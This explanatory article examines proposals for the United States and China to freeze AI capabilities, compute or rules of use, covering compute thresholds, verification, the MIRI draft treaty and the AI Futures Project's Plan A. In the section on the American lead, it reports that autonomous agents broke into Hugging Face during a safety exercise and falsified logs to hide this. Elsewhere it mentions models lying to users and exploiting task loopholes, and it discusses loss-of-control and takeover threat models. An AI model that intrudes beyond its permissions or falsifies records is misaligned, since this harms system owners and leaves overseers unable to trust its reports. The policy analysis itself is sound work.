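# Freezing AI capabilities or rules by agreement between rival powers: the case for and against

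## What a freeze on AI would fix, and where the United States and China stand

A freeze on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between states to hold some aspect of the technology at its present level or another agreed level. The idea comes from Cold War arms control, in which a freeze meant that both sides kept the weapons they had and stopped adding to them. The United States and China are the two states that matter most for AI. Their companies build most of the strongest systems, and each government regards the other as its main competitor. In September 2026 they agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other when something goes badly wrong, but they have not agreed to a freeze.

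### What an agreement could hold in place

Proposals differ first in what they would freeze. The parties could freeze capability, meaning what AI systems can do, by promising that nobody on their territory will train a model stronger than the best one in existence on the day of signing. They could freeze compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, by forbidding any training run above a stated number of arithmetic operations. Or they could freeze only the rules of use, for instance by promising that no AI system will ever fire a nuclear weapon without a human order. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding about use in November 2026, that humans must take part in military decisions. No written statement after their talks included it, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report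 by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

A halt is an agreement to stop developing more capable AI, and a pause is a halt with a planned end. Both target frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The worry behind them is often superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. In 2026, however, the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, so a White House document about SI may concern ordinary software. Trump told reporters in September that he dislikes "artificial" because it suggests something fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

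Under a reduction, unlike a freeze, the parties give up something they already have, such as a third of their AI chips. A ban forbids a thing outright, however much of it exists. With AI, the line between a freeze and a ban is blurry, because a ban on superintelligence would take away no existing system and would work much like a freeze at a stated level. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for both measures in a post that VOA quotes, urging Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence".

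A company that pauses its own training does less than an agreement would, because it can restart whenever it likes and its competitors have no obligation to pause. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, published essays on 30 November 2026 urging more caution in developing AI, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Their essays do not commit the American or Chinese government to anything.

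### How compute and algorithms produce capability

A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the main stage of training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of fragments. Each adjustment requires arithmetic operations, which are called FLOPs. By a common rule of thumb, the number of FLOPs in a training run is about six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments.

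Suppose a developer trains a model of one trillion parameters on 20 trillion fragments. The run takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 chips would finish in about 35 days, and 10,000 chips would need most of a year. A compute threshold is the number of training FLOP above which an agreement requires monitoring of a run or forbids it. A threshold of 10²⁶ would apply to this run however many chips the developer used, while a cap of 10,000 chips per developer would only make the run take longer.

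More compute generally yields a more capable model, because the developer can use more parameters, more training text, or both. But how much the model learns from a given amount of compute depends on the algorithms, which include the model's design, the choice and order of the training material, and the procedure for adjusting the parameters. Algorithmic efficiency refers to how little compute a given capability needs. If researchers find a method that halves the requirement, a developer under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP can train a model that would previously have needed 2 × 10²⁶, without buying more chips or breaking the rules. A freeze on compute therefore freezes capability only to the extent that methods stop improving, and so far they have continued to improve.

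Compute can also make a model more capable after training. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), describes OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, as the company's first reasoning model, which gains ability by using extra computation when it answers a problem. A limit on training runs alone would still allow gains of this kind.

If factories keep making chips during a halt, the stock will grow, and developers can use all of it for the training the halt had forbidden as soon as it ends. This unused potential is called an overhang, and the danger is that AI capabilities could jump suddenly when they would otherwise have risen gradually.

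### Verification, breakout and the security dilemma

Rivals who sign a freeze will want to know whether the other side is keeping it. Verification covers all the ways of finding out, from inspectors inside a data centre to national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote intelligence. An AI freeze is hard to verify partly because satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power lines but cannot show what is being computed inside.

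The violation states fear most is breakout, in which one party cheats, usually in secret at first, to win a decisive advantage before the other can respond. The key factor is the response window, the time a state has between detecting a breakout and losing its position. If a secret project needs six months to produce a decisive system and the rival discovers it after five, the rival has one month to respond. Better detection lengthens this window, but faster AI progress shortens it, so an inspection scheme that is adequate one year could be useless two years later.

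States may arm against each other even when neither intends to attack. Arbel and Tokson describe this as the security dilemma, in which one state takes a defensive measure, another perceives it as an offensive threat, and the resulting escalation leaves both less secure. Military AI programmes in the United States and China fit this pattern, because each looks prudent to the country running it and alarming to the other. Arbel and Tokson report that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered AI into a variety of military systems on the ground that "speed wins" in an arms race. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries do.

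Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that talk of a "race" creates the dilemma, since each round of investment is then taken as evidence that the competition is real. That is probably too strong, because a government that never used the word would still notice its rival's data centres. But the dilemma does explain the appeal of a freeze, which would let both sides stop without either going first. It also explains why a freeze without verification might make matters worse, because a state that has stopped and cannot see whether its rival has too has more to fear than before.

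### How far ahead the United States is

A freeze on AI is hard to write because the technology changes quickly. The release of o1 in September 2024 had only just turned the idea that a model could improve by computing longer over its answers from speculation into a product. By May 2026, Arbel and Tokson were describing laboratories that traded places on the leaderboards every month. That July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account cited in an earlier VOA report. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for the international governance of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told a Hong Kong forum around the start of December that recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps to design and train its successors,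 has already begun in the industry, DonanımHaber reports. By the time governments sign an agreement, the capability ceiling it sets could be well below the frontier.

The size of the American lead matters because the terms of a freeze would determine whether that lead lasts. If each country had to stay at its current level, the gap would become permanent. If both were capped at the current American level, China could still catch up, and the United States would lose its lead while complying with the agreement.

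On the last day of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump put the American lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two. He named no test, model or source for the figure in the remarks CBS News reported. He gave the lead as his reason for refusing to slow down or to open American technology to China, and a large lead suits that argument. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a less precise judgement that may be more useful. VOA reports that he thinks the United States still has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

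The history of reasoning models gives a much shorter interval. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI released o1. This measurement is real but narrow, because it covers one technique at one moment, now nearly two years ago. It also counts only the time between public releases, which leaves out however long OpenAI had the method in house beforehand. Arbel and Tokson explain the short gap by arguing that o1 showed competitors which direction worked, so they could skip the search for it even though OpenAI disclosed little about how it built the model.

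The gap in hardware is far greater. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes an interview in which Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own range of AI chips. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, so the chip gap is partly a result of policy. It also affects the models, though with a delay and much leakage.

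These estimates are compatible, because a country can be many years behind in making chips, a year behind in its best models, and a few months behind in reproducing a technique once someone has shown that it works. Comparing the strongest downloadable models with the strongest that companies keep on their own servers measures publishing habits as well as skill, and it leaves out any models that Chinese laboratories have not released. A test of one ability, such as breaking into computer networks, may show a wider or narrower gap than a general test, because a developer may have trained hard for that ability or deliberately suppressed it. The relevant gap for a halt on frontier models would be between the best systems each side has, released or not, which is the gap outsiders can see least well.

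However large the American lead in AI is, it may not last. Arbel and Tokson list the ways AI knowledge spreads: published papers, openly released models, employees who change jobs, espionage, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges on roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, which they attribute to factories, capital and craft knowledge that nobody can download. By that reasoning, the American lead in chips should outlast the lead in algorithms, and a freeze on compute would preserve the more durable of the two.

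### What Washington and Beijing have set up

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Trump and Xi then confirmed the arrangement at their summit in Washington.

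The White House published its version in a fact sheet late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the terms as a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of SI, meaning AI in general, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's Foreign Ministry published a one-page readout the next day with the same two elements, a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November. The one visible difference is the name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", while the account in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout.

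Neither side's terms, as these outlets report them, limit what anyone may build, how much compute they may use or what they may do with AI. Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". Berkowitz also points out that nobody has said what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what one government would have to tell the other.

Specialists whom VOA interviewed suggested which AI incidents the United States and China might report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an obvious trigger would be an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. He said each government would first have to make its major companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports, probably with technical staff assigned to the task.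 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that puts a hospital out of action. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Such reporting falls well short of a freeze, but a freeze would also need people on each side who learn of incidents promptly and have authority to report them to the rival.

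On 10 November, Bessent added that the two governments would use the dialogue to share testing methods and would create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wants the talks to move next to what developers must do before they release a system, which would be a step towards common rules.

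As of early December, it is unconfirmed whether the November exchange took place. On 24 November, Caixin still listed it as due that month, and UDN, writing before the 27th, reported that both sides had set it for that day. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they are next expected to meet at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami. HeadTopics' *Sheinbaum y Trump concertan cumbre G20 en Miami para firmar acuerdo comercial* gives the summit dates as 14 and 15 December. McGuire suspects that the modest terms of September may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

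### Three positions on going further

Supporters of a halt want the United States and China to stop developing more capable AI, at least until someone can show that people will keep control of it. Supporters of a freeze on rules would let development continue but have the two governments agree on fixed rules for what AI may do, especially in war. Opponents of any freeze want to keep building. They include Trump, who does not want to give up a lead, and Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee. Gao told the Hong Kong forum that development matters more than anything else and that regulators should restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

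## The case for halting frontier development by agreement

Supporters of a halt argue that an AI race endangers the countries in it. They could lose control of the systems they build or go to war over them, and whoever commands the strongest system could end up ruling everyone else. A government cannot escape these dangers by stopping alone, because its rival would carry on. If both stop, each keeps the AI it already has and both are safer than they were in the race. People who accept this argument still disagree about when to stop, for how long, and whether a country that cheated would gain anything.

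### What a race puts at risk

Most supporters of a halt worry first about control. Nobody can read a model's goals from its billions or trillions of parameters, or adjust those parameters by hand to give it different goals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues conclude in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, before someone builds superintelligence. They point out that developers had not solved even much easier problems by 2025. Users could still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks.

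None of that proves that a stronger model would kill everyone, but Scher and colleagues think they do not need proof, because no government would accept a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record.

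War and concentrated power are the other two dangers, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) connects all three. The title refers to proposals for an American superintelligence programme modelled on the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme. Such proposals assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then ask what else would have to be true.

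A decisive advantage over a nuclear power means being able to neutralise its nuclear weapons. A rival that saw a superintelligence project nearing completion would therefore have reason to sabotage or bomb the data centres and chip factories, and might hope to keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons the rival might hold back. It might not understand the implications of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing to build it, so there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity, construction and staff. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, in which case the race is too close for either side to spare time for safety.

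Good security does not solve the problem either. If spies can steal the model, the leader has funded its rival's progress, and if they cannot, the rival has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a simulation game in which players who were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real governments, which would be deciding whether to strike a nuclear power.

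Belief in a decisive advantage also makes the control problem worse. Other states would keep up if AI improved gradually, so only a sudden leap could produce such an advantage, and a sudden leap leaves the least time to check that methods of control still work on the new system. A system that could overwhelm foreign armies could also overwhelm the domestic one, so the company head, project director or security officials who ran it could stage a coup. A race would also require speed and secrecy, which would keep legislators and the public out of the decisions.

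Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, they estimate that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates date from 2025 and depend on imperfect comparisons of released models. If the estimates are roughly right, a treaty between the two countries would soon have to include everyone else.

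### Does a race really defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of racing create a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Advocates of racing often picture a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these incentives only if one reads the column player's score first.) A state therefore does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (10 points rather than 2), and to race if it expects its rival to race (1 rather than 0).

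If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. With scores like these, even poor verification would be enough, as Katzke and Futerman maintain.

The argument's weakness is its assumption that a state that races alone scores only 2. If that score were 9, each side would need to be 50% confident that the other would not race. At 9.9 it would need to be 91% confident, and above 10 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. So the argument works only if a state that races alone does badly even when it wins the race.

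The three dangers support that assumption unevenly. The risk of war deters a government from running a secret project only if its rival would find out in time. The risk of losing control deters only a government that believes the risk is real, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is. The threat to checks and balances matters to American voters and Congress, but it is a much weaker argument in Beijing, and a leader who expects to control the AI may not mind it.

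One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how much trust a treaty can require. Suppose that Washington is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers that as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. A treaty would change that decision only if it lowered Washington's estimate of a Chinese breakout to below 10%. Washington would therefore need more than 90% confidence in China, compared with the 11% required by the scores in the table. The difference comes entirely from guesses about how hard superintelligence is to control.

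The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. A government that expects an AI system to give a decisive advantage, but doubts that anyone could control it, should prefer a mutual halt if it can verify that the other side is complying. The argument does not show how to reach a halt, because mutual racing is also stable in a trust dilemma, where neither side gains by stopping first. It also does not apply to someone who only wants to stay ahead in technology and expects no sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman accept this and treat a general lead as a separate goal. Trump's wish to keep the American lead fits that goal.

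Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification partly because of research on why arms control is rare. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to make a state vulnerable. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when it has not spread through the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, which is why Katzke and Futerman consider a treaty on all AI infeasible. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because its enormous training clusters would stand out and no economy would depend on it yet. This is doubtful, because the companies that train frontier models also sell them to the public, so the next commercial model may also be the next step towards superintelligence.

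### The MIRI agreement: a low ceiling, starting now

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that a superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They published their draft treaty in November 2025 and describe its numbers as best guesses that need more study. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, covers the same fifteen articles and gives the same limits.

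Article I of the draft commits every party not to build superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do, so the draft limits training compute as a proxy for capability. It treats anyone who exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

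Article IV of the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government concerned must first report the code, the data and the planned amount of compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then both approve the run in writing. Anyone may do a training run below 10²² FLOP without asking. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. Many of those models can be downloaded and nobody can recall them, but a government can still stop people from improving them much.

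The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. The 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the previous section is 120 times that size. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by 2025, according to MIRI, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. People could keep using all these models, but new ones would be limited to less than a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better algorithms will make a 10²⁴ FLOP run more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

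The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. The council appoints the head of a technical body that tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head can change a threshold alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Each country could receive up to 20 surprise inspections a year, with access within 24 hours, but the council must agree to each one, so either government could block an inspection on its own soil. The draft partly compensates for this by having the technical body share everything it learns with both governments, which would also gather their own intelligence.

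The chip rules apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, governments must find all such clusters and move them into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners keep their chips and can run existing models on them, but they must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. The technical body tracks new chips from the factory onwards, and the council may cap production so that nobody can stockpile enough to break out of the agreement quickly.

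Algorithms could still improve under a limit on compute, so Article VIII also restricts research. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways of manufacturing them. The technical body sorts this work into research that may continue under supervision and research that nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications remains unrestricted, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. Developers may use only whitelisted training techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP.

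Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. The legal basis for restricting research is uncertain in the United States. Since 1946 the law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional, and the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question.

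Article XII allows parties to respond to violations with "Protective Actions". Governments would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans, but as a last resort they could sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, including those of states that never signed. The other parties promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. Katzke and Futerman think such clauses would hardly matter, since the shared fear of war would deter violations anyway. Scher and colleagues want the threat in writing because deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. But it is hard to imagine Beijing or Washington signing a clause that requires each to accept in advance that the other might bomb its data centres.

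The agreement has no end date. A party can leave with 12 months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues admit that exit rules are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The halt could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades.

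They do not expect governments to sign all this at once, so they propose six stages. In the first, the two heads of state rule out certain uses of AI, such as being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and each country starts counting its chips. In the second, senior officials get a secure channel, and the two governments exchange confidential reports every year and warn each other before major training runs. The governments negotiate binding limits in the third stage and put the full agreement into force in the fourth. In the fifth they solve the safety problems, and in the sixth they build superintelligence. The incident channel of September 2026 would be part of the second stage, though the terms announced then include neither the yearly reports nor the warnings.

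Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, surrender the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspectors might learn secrets they should not, and a government could abuse the systems for tracking chips and researchers. On the risk of abuse, they argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, which would be far worse for freedom. But this argument only applies if somebody can control a superintelligence, and they doubt that anyone could soon.

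Scher and colleagues judged that their draft agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in November 2025, but one of its assumptions may no longer hold. The draft concentrates on training and places fairly light restrictions on running existing models, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that those models could do much for AI research. If Xue Lan is right that models have begun to help design their successors, existing models could keep improving algorithms during a halt. Inspectors would then have to monitor how models are used as well as what developers are training. Scher and colleagues warn that this would be more invasive and much harder.

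### Plan A: grow first, then pause

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, as one of its authors recalled on a Lawfare podcast. *Plan A* is also written as a story, but the AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

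The two governments make their deal in 2029. According to the blogger hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs. Countries probably enforce the halt by verifying that chips are only running existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint regime called Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models.

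AI then grows quickly. In the early 2030s companies expand inside audited data centres called "whitesites", and the regime tracks 98.5% of AI chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news digest. The governments hold capabilities at the level of top human experts and formally pause development there from 2035 to 2040 while researchers work on alignment, after which development towards superintelligence restarts. The digest says the plan assumes that engineers need a year or two to develop verification that works without trust, and that it will take about ten years for anyone to build up computing power that nobody can track.

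*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a plan in which the expert-level models do much of the work during the pause. Developers first build strong controls, with independently trained AIs monitoring one another and teams of people trying to break the defences. They use better data, redesigned training and tools for examining a model's internal workings to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. They then put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, hoping to develop systems whose safety people can understand thoroughly or even prove. If that fails, the pause can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but he does not expect people to solve it in time.

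Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sympathetically describes Plan A as basically an arms-control deal that gives both countries time to become confident in their systems without worrying that the other is cutting corners. The same reasoning appears in the trust dilemma, but here it is applied to a deal under which capabilities would keep rising for years.

### How the two designs differ

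| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When it freezes capability | From the day it takes effect | 2035, after an earlier temporary stop to training |
| At what level | Existing models, with new training capped at 10²⁴ FLOP | Top human experts |
| Data centres | Stay under inspection, with a possible cap on new chips | Grow quickly under inspection |
| Research on better algorithms | Restricted, and partly forbidden | Continues in the open |
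| How it ends | No date, possibly after decades | 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved |

Scher and colleagues disagree with Plan A mainly about whether expert-level AI is a help or a hazard. Plan A would use those systems to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues call a plan to automate alignment research, at least as AI companies have described it, an irresponsible gamble. The first systems good enough to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones may be unsafe to build. The systems would also have to be either aligned already or controlled firmly enough to do honest work anyway, and Scher and colleagues think both unlikely. They also want to stop early because nobody can reliably tell when a dangerous capability is about to appear, whereas Plan A depends on stopping at a chosen level without overshooting it.

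An earlier halt would leave more time to respond if the deal collapsed. Under the MIRI limits, a party that broke out would start from today's models and a restricted stock of chips. In 2036 under Plan A, both sides would have AIs as good as the best human experts and far more data centres than today, so a breakout could succeed much faster. Scher and colleagues observe that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalent chips, the 98.5% figure would still leave 300,000 unmonitored, enough to finish the run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under two weeks.

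On the other hand, Plan A requires much less sacrifice than the MIRI agreement. Companies could keep growing for years, and the public would get expert-level AI. A government could defend that to voters and investors far more easily than a ban on training anything near the frontier. The MIRI agreement also depends on many successive governments in both countries keeping to it, possibly for decades.

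### Objections to Plan A, and the replies

The AI Futures Project's announcement drew long arguments from readers who share its fears. One objected that the plan regulates giant data centres but leaves researchers free to look for a far more efficient learning algorithm, which might make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that publishing the algorithms would help that search. This reader wanted rules like those for radar and nuclear secrets, with security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading results. Chinese officials would be permanently present in American laboratories, and American officials in Chinese ones.

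Another participant said the objection was overstated because Plan A includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress. Plan A's proponents replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety claims, but they were open to stricter rules if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the harm. A further reply pointed out that if each government has people in the other's laboratories, both will learn of any breakthrough, and each could then run the new system in secret. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad and said that the main benefit of secrecy was delay.

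Publishing a breakthrough does not avoid the problem either, because everybody then has it. A lot depends on whether small groups can make such breakthroughs. One participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, controlling the big data centres would slow algorithmic progress too.

Other readers thought the pause too short. The published scenario includes an alternative, Plan S, which aims for a much longer halt, and the authors told a critic that it "might even be better than Plan A". The proponent of a variant that would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of compute thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

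One reader summarised the case for the shorter pause as follows. The treaty will eventually fall apart and the race will resume, so governments should slow AI only as far as this lets alignment research get ahead. One critic wanted a pause of decades to raise human intelligence first, so that wiser people could make the decisions. Defenders of the shorter pause replied that greatly raising everyone's intelligence would be almost impossible in under 30 years, and that a few enhanced people might race faster.

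Another criticism is that the plan leaves out how the parties would make decisions. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it "half of a deal" because it explains in detail how to make compute visible to governments but includes no decision procedures. This matters most at the two turning points, when somebody has to declare that models have reached the agreed level and, later, that alignment is good enough to restart. Washington and Beijing could easily disagree about both. The MIRI draft, by contrast, keeps the limits where they are unless there is consensus to change them, so either government can prolong the halt by refusing to raise them. A state that has fallen behind might use that veto for reasons unrelated to safety.

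In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the American government could carry out its side. In the plan, an alarmed president quickly compels the laboratories, reorganises the data centres and commits the country for a decade. But private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property and constitutional claims. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington could address the property problem by taking private chips under the Fifth Amendment and paying compensation, though Congress would still have to vote for the money. Friedman also objects that the plan does not account for how AI could concentrate still more power in China's party-state.

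Semafor reports that people who want faster progress dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity as doom-mongering. Kokotajlo replied that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people who want the benefits of growth need to avoid the risks. His argument holds even if disaster is not inevitable, as long as it is likely enough to justify the delay.

### Who wants a slowdown and who wants a halt

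A slowdown lowers the rate at which AI improves, while a halt stops the improvement. If progress ran at half speed for ten years, developers would end up where they would otherwise have been after five. A slowdown is enough for someone who thinks that safety research only needs to catch up. Someone who thinks the next few steps could be fatal needs a halt, because under a slowdown developers would still take those steps, only later.

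Plan A has elements of both. In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe it as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development instead of a breakneck race. Its only long halt is the pause that starts in 2035.

Amodei's and Altman's essays of 30 November call for caution that is closer to a slowdown than a halt. In a 2024 essay, however, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman treat that essay as one of the main arguments for racing. Someone who still held that view could accept a slowdown as long as the democracies kept their lead, but not the MIRI agreement, which Scher and colleagues admit would give up that lead.

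Ansari's appeal for a pause and a ban on superintelligence goes further. Congress could impose both on American companies but neither on Chinese ones, so without an agreement her pause would face the six-month problem that Scher and colleagues describe.

A larger group wants to ban superintelligence without pausing frontier development. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. The MIRI halt would end on a similar condition. But the statement sets no limit on compute and does not say how far below superintelligence developers must stop. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty partly to show how such a ban could work in practice.

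## The case for freezing only the rules on how AI is used

A halt would require each government to stop building something valuable and to trust that the other had stopped too. Rules on use require less, because both countries could go on training any model they like and using AI throughout their armed forces, as long as they left certain decisions to people. Governments have talked most about two such decisions, whether to use nuclear weapons and whether to begin a major military operation. Supporters of a halt don't object to such rules, and promises about use are the first of the six stages that Scher and colleagues set out. The two sides disagree about whether to go further.

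### Why rivals might agree to this much

Rules on use let the leader keep its lead. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, a CNBC interviewer asked Bessent how the United States could restrict military AI together with China and still win the race. According to *Bessent* (Frudd 2026), an Epoch Times report on the interview, he replied that these are "two very different" matters, and that America must stay ahead whatever the two sides agree about human involvement. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, similarly said in a 2024 briefing, transcribed by the American Presidency Project, that the two countries could manage risk in vital areas "even with competition". Such rules also leave China, the follower, free to catch up.

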